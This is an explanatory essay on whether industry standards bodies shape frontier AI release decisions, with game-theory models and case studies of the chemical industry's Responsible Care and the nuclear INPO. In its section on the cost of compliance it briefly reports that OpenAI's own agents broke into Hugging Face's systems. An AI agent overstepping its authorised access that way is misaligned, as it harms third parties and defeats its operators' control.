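# Industry-convened standards bodies and AI release decisions

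## Who sets the standards, how releases are decided, and what would show influence

An industry-convened standards body is an organisation whose standards describe the conduct of the companies that found, fund or mainly staff it. Artificial intelligence has several, through which the developers of frontier models (those at or near the most capable level of their time) agree on what responsible deployment consists of: which dangers to test for, what safeguards to add and how much to tell the public. Each of these developers still makes its release decisions alone, choosing whether, when, to whom and with what safeguards to make a model available.

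It is an open question whether the agreements affect release decisions. A standard may shape conduct, so that companies release differently than they otherwise would, or it may only codify what members already do. Standards can also matter to outsiders, because journalists, customers and judges need a baseline level of care below which they criticise a release, punish it or find it negligent. A text that most of an industry has signed is an obvious candidate for that baseline.

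The main argument for letting companies write the standards is that they know more than regulators. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, assume that developers are best placed to invent safety practices and that regulators have limited expertise and access to information. But they also argue that market incentives will probably push developers to underinvest in safety, since much of the cost of an accident would fall on other people and could exceed what the developer is able to pay. They add that democratic governments ought to have a say in technology that may transform society. These arguments don't settle whether the standards have any effect, because a company with poor incentives may still follow a standard if its rivals do, and a well-informed body may still write a standard that adds nothing new.

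### Kinds of body

The simplest kind is the trade forum. Companies in one line of business pay its fees and sit on its board, and its staff turn the companies' experience into guidance. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* page, member fees fund the forum, representatives of the members oversee it, and it does not lobby. Outsiders can comment on its texts, but members stay closely involved in writing them. When the forum opened a draft framework to public comment in late 2026, it said it would review the comments in consultation with its members.

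A multistakeholder partnership, such as the Partnership on AI, involves universities, charities and media organisations in drafting guidance alongside the companies. These outside groups can change the wording, and their agreement gives the guidance some credibility that a trade forum's lacks, but they cannot make a company follow it.

In a technical consortium, engineers from the member companies write a specification so that their products work together. One example is the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which publishes a format for recording where a picture or video came from. Compliance with a specification is easier to check than compliance with guidance on responsible conduct, because software either reads the file correctly or doesn't. But a specification mostly sets out how to do something, and it rarely bears on whether to release a model at all.

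A self-regulatory organisation has the most power of the four, because it writes and enforces rules for its own industry, often under a public regulator. In the United States, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority examines and fines brokerage firms and can expel them, under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. Frontier AI has had no working equivalent. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a legal study, describes the Frontier Model Forum as at most an early form of one, still very far from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which American nuclear operators police one another. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes an institution to oversee the auditors of AI companies, with the power to accredit them, withdraw accreditation and fine them for serious violations. The proposal is modelled on financial regulation, where private standard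 setters work under public oversight.

Governments also convene companies. The White House in 2023 and the hosts of the Seoul summit in 2024 each gathered a set of voluntary commitments, which are public promises that no law compels companies to make. A company that breaks its promise is embarrassed before a government as well as its peers, but faces no other sanction. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), which compares several AI governance arrangements, rates such pledges as the weakest in design because the laboratories define what safety means, judge whether they have met their own definition and interpret the results, and no institution can compel them to change, delay or withdraw a deployment.

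Formal standards organisations differ from all of these in who votes. The members of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) are national standards bodies, one for each country. Committees of experts, many from industry, draft a text, and the national bodies then vote on it. A company can send an engineer to the committee but has no vote of its own. This process is slow. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that traditional standards update over years while AI capabilities change within months. ISO's main AI standard, ISO 42001, covers how an organisation manages AI in general, so a company could be certified and still release a badly tested model.

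In Europe, the distinction between formal standards and industry standards has become less clear. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), the European Union's AI Act depends on technical standards and codes of practice to turn its broad requirements into concrete duties, and gives industry a substantial role in shaping both.

### How a developer decides on a release

Most large developers publish a frontier safety framework, a company's own rules on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. OpenAI's procedure is the example here because the company has described it at some length and an unreleased model named Astra strained it in the summer of 2026.

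Under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI first tests a model with automated evaluations that measure proxies for dangerous abilities. It treats the result of a single round as a lower bound on what the model can do, because the same model may later do more with better prompting or tools.

The company then compares the results with capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability at which a framework requires stronger safeguards or no release. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) cut the company's levels to two: High, for abilities that could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and Critical, for abilities that could open new ones. Automated tests can help to rule a threshold out, but a high score does not prove that the model has crossed it. Human experts therefore attack the model, outside evaluators may run longer studies, and the company judges all the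 evidence together. It has at times treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule that out.

In August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). A model at that level can find unknown flaws in secure systems, or plan and carry out sophisticated attacks on well-protected targets, with little or no human guidance.

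The safeguards OpenAI requires depend on the level. At High, it requires sufficient safeguards before deployment. At Critical, it also requires them during development, whether or not it plans a release. For Astra, these included isolated test environments, tighter network access and stronger encryption of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and the company paused work on Astra that did not meet the stricter rules. OpenAI then estimates the residual risk, which is the risk that remains with the safeguards in place. If that risk is too high, it does not deploy the model until further measures reduce it.

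The next step is sign-off. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of internal leaders, recommends what safeguards a deployment needs. Company leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the outcome. Anthropic has given outsiders a somewhat larger role in checking its reasoning. It says that since April 2026 its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees separate from management, may request external review of the company's reports on its models' risks, and that the Trust approves the choice of reviewers. This review does not amount to a veto over a release. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Who Can Say No?* that at most laboratories an outsider can ask, warn or publish but cannot stop anything.

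Access then widens in stages. OpenAI's post *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes three: research in sealed environments, use by employees, and availability to people outside the company. A safety review comes before each move to the next stage. Within the last stage, a developer can again widen access gradually, from selected testers to selected customers to everyone, or offer the public a version that refuses certain requests. Much of what a standard might change is how access is staged and restricted, which a simple count of releases and cancellations would miss.

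The developer publishes a system card, also called a model card, at launch to report the tests, risks and safeguards. The card is usually the best evidence outsiders have of what happened at the earlier steps, though it was written by the company that made the release decision.

A standard's effects may not all show up in the launch date. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that a release is the last of potentially hundreds of decisions, and that earlier ones, such as which evaluations to run or which incidents to class as minor, may have made it inevitable. By the time the Safety Advisory Group meets, a team may have spent months and a great deal of money assuming the release will be approved.

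### How an agreed definition could change the decision

Only a shared standard can influence releases by assuring each developer of what the others will do. A developer may be willing to test for longer but still release early for fear that a rival will. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that each company can slow its own pace but not that of the others. Companies have addressed this fear in their own rules. In 2025, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, check that it did not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards at a more protective level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has an appendix on commitments related to competitors. If each company's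 caution depends on the caution of others, a credible statement of what they will all do could change how each one acts.

A standard might also help people inside the company. A safety researcher who wants another month has a stronger case if she can cite a text her employer has signed, because she can then appeal to the company's own commitment and not just her opinion of the risk. How much this helps depends on arrangements that a standard doesn't create by itself. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, a challenge counts when it comes before the decision, from someone whose pay and promotion don't depend on the decision going through, and when a record shows whether the company accepted, overrode or ignored it. It may also matter who signed the standard. The board members in the Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025) are mostly heads of policy, governance or public affairs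 at their companies, and a promise made in that part of a company may have little influence on the people who set launch dates.

Reputational pressure works only if outsiders can tell when a company has broken a standard. Schuett and colleagues distinguish a principle, such as that frontier systems should be safe and secure, from a rule that names the protocol for testing them. A journalist can report that a company skipped a test required by the protocol, but would struggle to show that it broke the principle. Schuett and colleagues also warn that specific rules go out of date and encourage box-ticking, so the wording that best supports public criticism may not be the wording that best reduces risk.

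Buyers and insurers can add financial pressure. A bank or a hospital can write a standard into its purchasing contracts, and an insurer can charge more to a developer that ignores it or refuse to cover that developer. *Frontier AI Auditing* expects customers, investors and insurers to serve as a stopgap until formal requirements arrive. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* gives insurers a larger role. One developer's carelessness could devastate the whole industry, but only that developer saves money by being careless, so each firm has a reason to let the others pay for safety. An insurer that covers all of them has no such reason and could become the body through which the industry regulates itself.

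The last route is through law, because legislators who need a text quickly may adopt an existing one. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes company frameworks as a foundation for California's SB-53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. Courts may also treat common practice as evidence of what a careful company does. Once this happens, the law influences company practice in turn, and it becomes hard to tell which text a company is obeying. For example, OpenAI (2026) introduced its governance framework as an explanation of how its practices align with the Californian law and the European code of practice.

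### Two developers and two more months of testing

A small example shows when assurance is enough. Two developers, A and B, have models of similar ability. Each must decide whether to test for two more months or release now, without seeing the other's choice. The numbers are invented and represent everything a developer cares about, including profit, reputation and avoiding an accident.

| | B tests | B releases now |
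|---|---|---|
| **A tests** | A gets 4, B gets 4 | A gets 0, B gets 3 |
| **A releases now** | A gets 3, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If A is sure that B will test, A earns 4 by testing and 3 by releasing, so A tests. If A is sure that B will release, A earns 0 by testing and 2 by releasing, so A releases. The same holds for B. If both test or both release, neither gains by changing course alone, so both outcomes are stable. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag together or a hare alone.

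A's choice depends on how likely A thinks B is to test. Let *p* be that probability. Testing is then worth 4*p* to A, and releasing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Testing is better when 4*p* is greater than 2 + *p*, which means *p* must be above two thirds. At even odds A releases, although both developers would be better off if both tested. A shared standard that each believes the other will follow raises *p* above two thirds, and each then tests out of self-interest, without the need for fines or inspectors. This works even if the standard only requires what the developers already wanted to do. But the standard must be credible, and a signature from a company with a history of breaking such promises may barely change *p*.

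A standard can also fail just because it leaves out one serious competitor. Suppose A faces several rivals, and an early release by any of them removes the benefit of waiting. If A thinks each rival is 90 per cent likely to test, independently of the others, then with three rivals the chance that all of them test is about 73 per cent, and A tests. But with four rivals the chance falls to about 66 per cent, just under two thirds, and A releases.

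Suppose the lone releaser's payoff rises from 3 to 5, perhaps because the first model on the market wins customers who will not switch later. If B tests, A earns 4 by testing and 5 by releasing. If B releases, A earns 0 by testing and 2 by releasing. Releasing is better for A in both cases, so trust no longer helps. Even if A fully believes B's promise to test, A does better by releasing. Both developers therefore release and get 2 each, when they could have had 4 each by testing. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and a standard that consists only of a promise fails in it.

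A penalty for early release can solve this problem. Suppose a developer that releases early loses an amount *F*, whether through lost contracts, a higher insurance premium, a fine or public disgrace. Against a rival that tests, releasing now earns 5 − *F*, which is less than the 4 from testing if *F* is greater than 1. If *F* is between 1 and 2, A is back in the earlier problem and still needs some confidence that B will test. For example, when *F* is 1.5, testing is better for A only if *p*, the probability that B tests, is above one half. If *F* is above 2, testing is better whatever B does. The penalty must also be likely. A loss of 4 that follows only one breach in four averages 1 per breach, which leaves A no worse off for breaking the standard.

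Rivals can penalize an early release themselves, because they compete again with every generation of models. Suppose that B, once beaten to the market, never waits again. A then gains 1 by releasing early but loses 2 in every later round. If A values each round at a fraction *d* of the one before, the later losses total 2*d*/(1 − *d*), which exceeds 1 when *d* is above one third, so a moderately patient company would hold back. This holds only if B notices the breach and the later rounds are worth having. The argument fails if one early release could decide the whole contest, and Schuett and colleagues note that developers who believe in a winner-takes-all prize may sacrifice safety to win it.

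Nobody outside the companies knows which of the two tables describes frontier AI in a given year, and the answer may differ between a routine update and a model far ahead of its rivals. Much of the disagreement about voluntary standards is about which table applies. People who expect the standards to work tend to think developers would all prefer to wait and need only reassurance that the others will too. Those who expect little from the standards think the advantage of releasing first outweighs any promise to wait.

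### Five tests of influence

Nobody can observe how a company would have released a model without a given standard, so evidence of the standard's influence has to be indirect. Five tests can provide some of that evidence: timing, strictness, cost, comparison and stated reasons.

The timing test compares when a practice began with when the standard was published. If a company already did what a standard later asked for, the standard did not cause the company to start. In February 2025, OpenAI (2025) reported its progress on the commitments it had made around the Bletchley and Seoul summits, and included its Preparedness Framework of December 2023. Companies made the Seoul commitments in May 2024, so those commitments cannot be the origin of the framework. The Bletchley summit took place a month before the framework appeared, so it may have prompted the framework, but the order of events doesn't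 rule out other causes. The test can also miss a standard's influence. Companies that spend a year negotiating a standard know what is coming and may adopt the practice early, so the date talks began can matter more than the date of publication.

A standard can come after one member's practice but before another's. In September 2026 OpenAI published guidelines for reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. It presented them as a record of what it had learned so far and said it was working on a framework to codify them, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. If an industry body adopted those guidelines, it would be codifying what OpenAI had already learned, but they might be new to another member.

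A standard's strictness is judged against what the least careful member was already doing at the time of agreement. If the text demanded no more than that, every member could sign without changing anything, and any effect must come by some other path. Bodies that decide by consensus drift easily towards such texts, because the least careful member has to agree too. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists features that recur across company policies, including conditions for halting development and a timetable for evaluations. A standard made up only of features that every member's policy already contained would fail the strictness test. Vague wording also fails it, but less visibly. The online commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that OpenAI's 2025 revision is not much of a commitment, because the sections on safeguards do not specify the level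 of assurance the company must reach. A strict text shows only that members had something to change, not whether they changed it, and outsiders often know too little about the least careful member to apply the test with confidence.

Cost is the most persuasive of the five when the evidence exists, because firms seldom give up revenue for show. The test is whether a company delayed, narrowed or dropped a release to meet the standard. OpenAI provided clear examples in 2026. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models meant for deployment and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. It accepted a monitoring system that increases the computing needed for the work it monitors by an estimated 20 per cent, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). By November it was also holding back a later model, GPT-6.1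 Astra, and saying openly that its new requirements slow its releases.

Yet the delays followed an incident in which OpenAI's own agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the stricter rules were OpenAI's. They show that written requirements can hold up a release, but not that a requirement agreed between companies has done so. The absence of a visible delay is also weak evidence that a standard had no influence, since a developer that plans for two extra months of testing from the beginning will never announce a delay. A better measure would be the number of decisions that changed after somebody challenged them, which Rosenbacke and colleagues want companies to publish.

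One way to look for influence is to compare members with similar companies that did not join. Comparing only their current practices can't show influence, because members may look better simply because careful companies join. Some bodies openly select for care, such as the Frontier Model Forum, which requires its members to have a track record of safety. A better comparison is how much each group changed after a standard was introduced. Suppose that members followed 8 of 10 recommended practices before a standard and 9 after it, while non-members went from 4 to 7. Members would still be ahead, but non-members would have improved three times as much, so the figures would not be evidence that the standard worked. This comparison is still limited because there are few frontier developers and hardly any of those outside a given body resemble those inside it. Outsiders may also copy a published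 standard without joining, which would hide real influence.

The test of stated reasons is whether release documents, or outside judges of a release, name the standard. OpenAI writes that its governance framework takes account of a risk-management framework from the US standards agency NIST, a proposal by the evaluation organisation METR, the ISO 42001 standard and industry best practices. It also writes that its risk assessment draws on feedback from bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum where appropriate. This shows that OpenAI is aware of these sources, but does not connect any of them to a particular choice about a particular model.

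A closer link appeared in November 2026, when OpenAI agreed to let four outside evaluators work with its internal models and systems. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the company said the assessments also supported its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of that autumn. The Accord was one of several pressures on the company, which California had just sued over the Hugging Face incident and others, and any of them might have been enough alone. A developer can easily cite a standard to justify a decision it has already made, and it may follow a standard without ever mentioning it. It is more informative when a reporter, a customer or a court measures a release against a standard. That shows the standard has begun to serve as a baseline, though not why the developer acted as it did.

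The most convincing evidence of influence would be a release document that names a clause of a shared standard and a delay it caused, from a company that had not previously followed the practice the clause requires.

A standard can fail all five tests in its first year and still matter later. Safety practices cost money at every release, and companies are more tempted to shorten them when a rival is close or investors are impatient. A company can quietly drop a safety test it never committed to in writing, but if it has promised the test, it has to break its word or amend the text, and critics can cite either. In the first version of the two-developer example, a text that merely records the testing both companies already do would change nothing that year. It would become useful when one company has a new chief executive or a bad quarter and the other begins to doubt that it will keep testing.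 If the text keeps confidence above two thirds, testing continues. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* describes the decline that the text might prevent, in which one laboratory weakens its standards and the market gives the others a reason to follow.

A company's own framework is a weak constraint of this kind because the company can rewrite it on its own. The original version of Anthropic's policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next capability level. Later versions followed, and GovAI describes the one from February 2026 as substantially updated. OpenAI was preparing another version of its own framework in August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). A revision can tighten rules as easily as loosen them, but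 one firm makes the decision. A shared standard is harder to loosen because other members would have to agree, though they might all agree at once. It can even do harm if it gives more careful members a respectable minimum to lower their practices to. To find out whether a standard that codifies an existing practice has helped preserve it, one would have to check, after a period of real commercial pressure, whether members kept up the practice while comparable outsiders let it go.

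## Two older industries: chemical plants and nuclear power

Most American chemical companies never joined the trade association that wrote the industry's pollution and safety codes. The US government has collected figures on toxic releases from individual plants since 1987, and economists have used them to compare members with outsiders over many years. Nuclear power also has decades of safety data, but every American utility with a reactor belongs to the industry's own body, so there are no outsiders to compare them with.

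### Responsible Care

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The company's plant in Institute, West Virginia, also had a leak soon afterwards, and the public blamed the whole industry. King and Lenox report in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that the share of Americans with a favourable view of chemical companies fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990, and that most people did not distinguish one company from another. Nash, who has compared several industry codes, finds that trade associations police their members' environmental practices only where citizens and government distrust the industry or think it inherently unsafe.

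The Chemical Manufacturers Association, now the American Chemistry Council, adopted a programme called Responsible Care at the end of the 1980s and made it a condition of membership. Members accepted ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes covered pollution, the safety of chemical processes, employees' health, transport, customers' use of products, and emergency planning with neighbours. They listed procedures a company should have but set no results for it to achieve. The pollution code, for example, asked for continuing reductions in waste without giving an amount, and King and Lenox note that a company could comply by using less paper in its offices.

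Each company graded its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result, but no outsider had to check it. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it never did, and antitrust law limits how far competitors may go in punishing one another. A member of its board described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association relied on thousands of meetings a year, where better companies could put pressure on laggards and share useful methods. It also had a panel of outside advisers until 2000, when it abolished the panel. A former panel member writes in Gadfly's *Environmental Ethics* that self-regulation was a partial success at best and no replacement for government rules.

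In theory, the meetings could have been enough. Executives whose plants lag behind may feel embarrassed in front of their peers, and companies may learn cheaper ways to cut waste. But a programme without sanctions also attracts companies that want membership to shield them from criticism. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, discusses this in terms of adverse selection, moral hazard and free riding. Dirty companies have the most to gain from a respectable label, members can neglect the codes once they have the label, and every company benefits from the industry's better reputation whether or not it helped to earn it. *Policing Pollution* (1994), a report for Australia's Criminology Research Council, had already identified such collective-action problems in the programme.

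### Effects on pollution and accidents

King and Lenox studied 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies between 1987 and 1996. Only 130 of the companies were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but they were large and owned about a third of the facilities. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity, since a pound of arsenic does far more harm than a pound of rubbing alcohol. They estimated how much a facility of a given size and line of business would normally emit in each year, and measured performance as the gap between this estimate and the facility's reported emissions.

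The companies that joined were dirtier than comparable companies that stayed out, the reverse of the usual selection effect. After 1990 members also improved more slowly than non-members, by about 0.045 of a standard deviation a year for companies and 0.021 for single facilities. King and Lenox then compared each company only with itself over time, to allow for differences between companies that the data didn't capture. The estimates were still negative but no longer statistically significant. This check was weak because it relied on only the few companies that joined or left between 1990 and 1996. King and Lenox are therefore cautious about claiming that the programme did harm, and more confident that it did not speed up members' progress.

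They also estimated, at the company level, that after the programme began the yearly fall in emissions sped up by about 11 percentage points among non-members but only about 2 among members. One explanation they offer is that Responsible Care may have affected non-members more, by drawing the attention of activists and regulators to them. If so, comparing members with non-members understates what the programme achieved. According to The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), Lenox gave a simpler explanation for the industry's overall progress, attributing it mainly to public pressure and more efficient production.

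The weak point of this study is selection. If the companies that join are those that find pollution hardest to reduce, members will improve slowly even if the programme helps them. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* addresses this with an instrumental variable, a factor that makes a company more likely to join but has no direct effect on pollution at the plant being studied. The factor it uses is the circumstances of the company's other plants. If Dow Chemical, for example, faced strict local rules in New Jersey, it would have to clean up there anyway, so joining Responsible Care would cost it less. Membership would also apply to its plant in Louisiana. Since the New Jersey rules don't directly affect that plant, a change in its pollution that goes with them would probably come from membership. For companies with a single plant, the study uses other factors,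 such as whether the company belonged to the association before Responsible Care existed.

Their working paper covers 2,735 plants owned by 1,523 companies between 1988 and 2001. On average, membership did not reduce pollution per employee, and in several versions of the analysis it raised toxicity-weighted air pollution per employee by 7 to 9 per cent. In the version published in 2013, which covers 3,278 plants and 1,759 companies, membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent on average. Pollution across the sample was falling by about 4 per cent a year, so the increase was equivalent to nearly four years of that decline.

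These estimates depend on the assumption that conditions in New Jersey affect pollution in Louisiana only through a company's membership in Responsible Care. If Dow's engineers took a cleaner process from one plant to the other, the estimates would include that improvement in the effect of membership, and the true effect would be worse than estimated. If Dow instead moved its dirtiest production to Louisiana to escape the New Jersey rules, the estimates would attribute pollution to Responsible Care that it didn't cause. The researchers ran statistical checks on the assumption, but such checks can't establish whether it holds. The size of the effect also changed considerably between the two versions of the paper. Its direction is more trustworthy because King and Lenox found a similar one using a different method.

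The evidence on accidents favours the programme. Using an instrumental variable on data from 2,963 plants over the same years, the same two economists estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants each year, a fall of 69.3 per cent. When they instead matched members with similar non-members, they found a much smaller reduction of 0.66 per 100 plants. The results may differ from those for pollution because an explosion is expensive for the company and makes the news, whereas few people notice a plant that emits somewhat more than it should.

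An accident at one chemical company also costs the others money. Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008) that this harm grew after a major crisis and shrank once Responsible Care existed. Companies may therefore have had good reason to support the programme even if it did not reduce their emissions.

The American Chemistry Council, the trade association, still advertises the programme by reporting that, as of 2024, its members' employee safety record was almost three times better than that of the chemical industry overall. This comparison doesn't account for which companies join. Large companies with big safety departments might well have had that lead before they became members.

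### Certification by outside auditors

The association overhauled Responsible Care in 2002, partly because the law had come to cover most of the programme's original activities. *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013) cites an estimate that laws and regulations covered 13 per cent of these activities in 1988 and 75 per cent in 2002. So the codes at first went well beyond the law, though not necessarily beyond what members already did.

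The new version required independent auditors to visit each member's headquarters and plants. Certification began in 2005, every member had to complete its audits by the end of 2007, and each certificate lasts three years. King had reason to hope that this would help, since *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, his piece for the Tuck School of Business, lists impartial checks on compliance among the features of effective programmes, along with an outside threat to discipline members and forums in which members can change the rules. He also writes that, according to a federal government report, his work with Lenox played a direct role in helping Responsible Care achieve its promise.

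The later data are disappointing. In the published version of their paper, Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) used data on 821 chemical plants from 1996 to 2010 to compare the change in emissions at members' plants after certification with the change at other plants, and found no discernible effect. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, made the same comparison for accidents at 1,136 facilities and found no significant effect either. Both studies could have missed small effects, and if membership had already prevented many accidents in the 1990s, auditors had less left to improve.

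The scope of the audits probably matters more. Auditors certified that a company had a system for setting environmental goals and reviewing its progress. Certification did not require emissions below any particular level, so a company with modest goals could pass.

### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Shares in electric utilities across the country fell, including those of companies with no connection to the plant. The utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) the same year. Its founding chairman, whom Barnett and King quote, said that each company with a reactor licence "is a hostage of each other licensee". Joseph Rees named his 1994 book *Hostages of Each Other* after this idea, and it is still the standard study of INPO.

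INPO sets detailed performance objectives and sends a team to each plant about every two years to check how well the plant meets them. The teams include experienced people from other utilities, who know what a well-run control room looks like and are hard to mislead. Each plant receives an overall rating from 1, the best, to 5. INPO keeps its reports and ratings confidential so that operators will discuss their mistakes without fear of press coverage or lawsuits.

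Utilities still face pressure to improve despite the secrecy, because their chief executives meet every year and learn how one another's plants have done. An executive with a bad rating has to explain himself to people whose own reactors depend on his. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, calls the arrangement unique in its *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report*. The utilities oversee INPO, yet they gave it ample authority to press individual members for changes.

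A bad rating also costs money. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer that the utilities own, requires its members to belong to INPO and considers their ratings when it sets premiums. The utilities pay for one another's losses through the insurer, so they all have a financial interest in finding a badly run plant before it has an accident.

The NRC's power to license reactors and close them backs up this system. Rees called the NRC the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". According to King and Lenox, INPO had twice shared its assessment of a plant with the NRC, and one of the inspections that followed led to a shutdown order.

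The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, a central case in Rees's book, suggests how much INPO's influence depended on the regulator. INPO had criticised the plant for years with little result. In March 1987 the NRC closed it after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then told the utility's board that the company needed major changes, and its two top executives left in 1988. Peer pressure had failed while the plant was running and earning money, but it worked once the plant was shut and the owner had to convince the NRC that it could restart safely.

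### How much of the safety record is INPO's doing

The people closest to INPO give it a lot of credit. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture* reports that its chief executive and a former chairman told a presidential commission in 2010 that self-regulation had transformed safety and performance. E&E News' *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* quotes NRC chair Ho Nieh as saying that today's high levels of safety "are possible because of what INPO does". The article also notes that the United States has not had a nuclear accident since Three Mile Island. The regulator's endorsement carries more weight than INPO's own, though the two work closely together and jointly prepared the country's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026).

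The absence of accidents is weaker evidence than it seems. Roughly a tenth of all American reactor operation to date had taken place by 1979. If the risk had never changed and there was bound to be one serious accident, there was a low but not negligible chance, one in ten, that it would fall in that first tenth. A clean record can also hide near misses. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten a large hole in the lid of the reactor vessel, a problem both INPO and the NRC had missed for years.

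Routine measures such as unplanned shutdowns and workers' radiation doses are more useful because they produce data every year. These measures improved greatly from the 1980s onwards, and the plants almost certainly became better run. It is much harder to tell how much of the improvement was due to INPO, because the NRC tightened its rules on training, control rooms and emergency plans after Three Mile Island, just as INPO was starting work. *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry*, published by the industry's trade association, NEI, credits INPO, the NRC and the NRC's later decision to concentrate on the most serious risks, all in the same sentence. The underlying difficulty, as Gamper-Rabindran and Finger point out, is that when almost every company in an industry joins a programme at once, researchers have nothing to compare it with.

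The evidence for INPO is therefore mostly case history. It supports the view that INPO pushed utilities beyond what the rules required and spread lessons between plants faster than a regulator would have. It does not show that INPO could have done this without the NRC, and no study has quantified INPO's contribution.

INPO also has critics within the nuclear world. Devanney argues that the big utilities control it, that it has no competitor, and that it ignores the cost of what it asks for. He writes that a plant's dues are about as large as its liability insurance premium. E&E News reports that several nuclear startups are reluctant to join. If they stay out, INPO will for the first time have to protect the industry's reputation from companies it does not inspect.

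### Why the two programmes differed

King and Lenox conclude that an industry's own code may need sanctions from "informed outsiders", people who know enough to judge a company and have no stake in the verdict. Responsible Care began without outside checks, and its later experience shows that such checks do little if they examine the wrong thing or if a poor result has few consequences. INPO's inspectors are insiders in one sense, since they come from the industry, but they grade how people actually run a reactor, and a bad grade affects the owner's insurance and its chief executive's standing.

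The utilities could also be strict with one another at little financial risk. For most of INPO's early life they were local monopolies whose prices the state regulated, so they could recover the cost of safety from customers and lost no sales by helping a neighbour. Chemical companies compete, and a plant that spends more on pollution control than its rivals may lose business.

The two bodies also had different purposes. The chemical association began as a lobby against harmful regulation, and King and Lenox observe that a trade association can protect its members' reputation by influencing public opinion without reducing pollution. INPO does not lobby; the utilities' trade association does that.

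The oil industry had to choose between these models after the 2010 Deepwater Horizon disaster. The presidential commission on the spill recommended a safety body like INPO, and Claims Journal (2010) reports that its co-chairman, Bill Reilly, wanted this body in addition to strong federal regulation. The American Petroleum Institute, the industry's lobby, responded with its own programme. According to NEI Nuclear Notes (2011), an industry blog, the institute promised independent audits and the best practices of both the nuclear and the chemical industries. The plan adopted the inspections but kept the programme under the institute's control.

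### Objections to the comparison with AI

Frontier AI has few leading developers, as nuclear power had few utilities, and its developers may also share a reputation. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes nuclear energy as the most direct parallel to frontier AI among the industries it examines, because an accident in either could cause more damage than the industry could pay for. The paper acknowledges that the sources and likelihood of an AI catastrophe are less clear.

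Competition is a serious objection to peer inspection among AI developers. A utility's engineer who inspected another utility's reactor learned nothing that would help take that utility's customers. An engineer from one AI developer who inspected another's unreleased model would see valuable secrets, and the two companies might be weeks apart in a race to release. Outside evaluators could replace peers, but they would know less about how an AI developer works internally.

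A shared reputation may also be weaker when customers can switch. A business that loses confidence in one developer's model can buy another's the same day, so a rival's scandal could increase sales. But even fierce competitors can share the damage. Barnett and King cite research on the car industry which found that when Ford or Chrysler recalled cars, General Motors lost more than the company that issued the recall. How far this holds in AI may depend on whether the public blames the developer or the technology.

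Measurement is a harder problem. King and Lenox had years of emissions reports from thousands of plants, and they warn that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries. AI has no comparable data. A reactor changes little from year to year, so its past record is evidence of how safe it is now, but each new AI model differs from the last and may be dangerous in new ways. Without a measure of harm that outsiders can check, nobody could prove it if an AI standards body repeated the history of Responsible Care.

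The lack of a regulator and an insurer may matter most. American developers do not need a licence to release a model, so they cannot lose one as a reactor operator can. A mutual insurer could supply some of the pressure, but *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* concludes that one covering catastrophic AI risks is unlikely to form unless the government makes such insurance compulsory. Even a licensing regulator does not guarantee safety. Kierans and colleagues cite research which found that, in Japan before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, formal compliance procedures coexisted with "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable facts.

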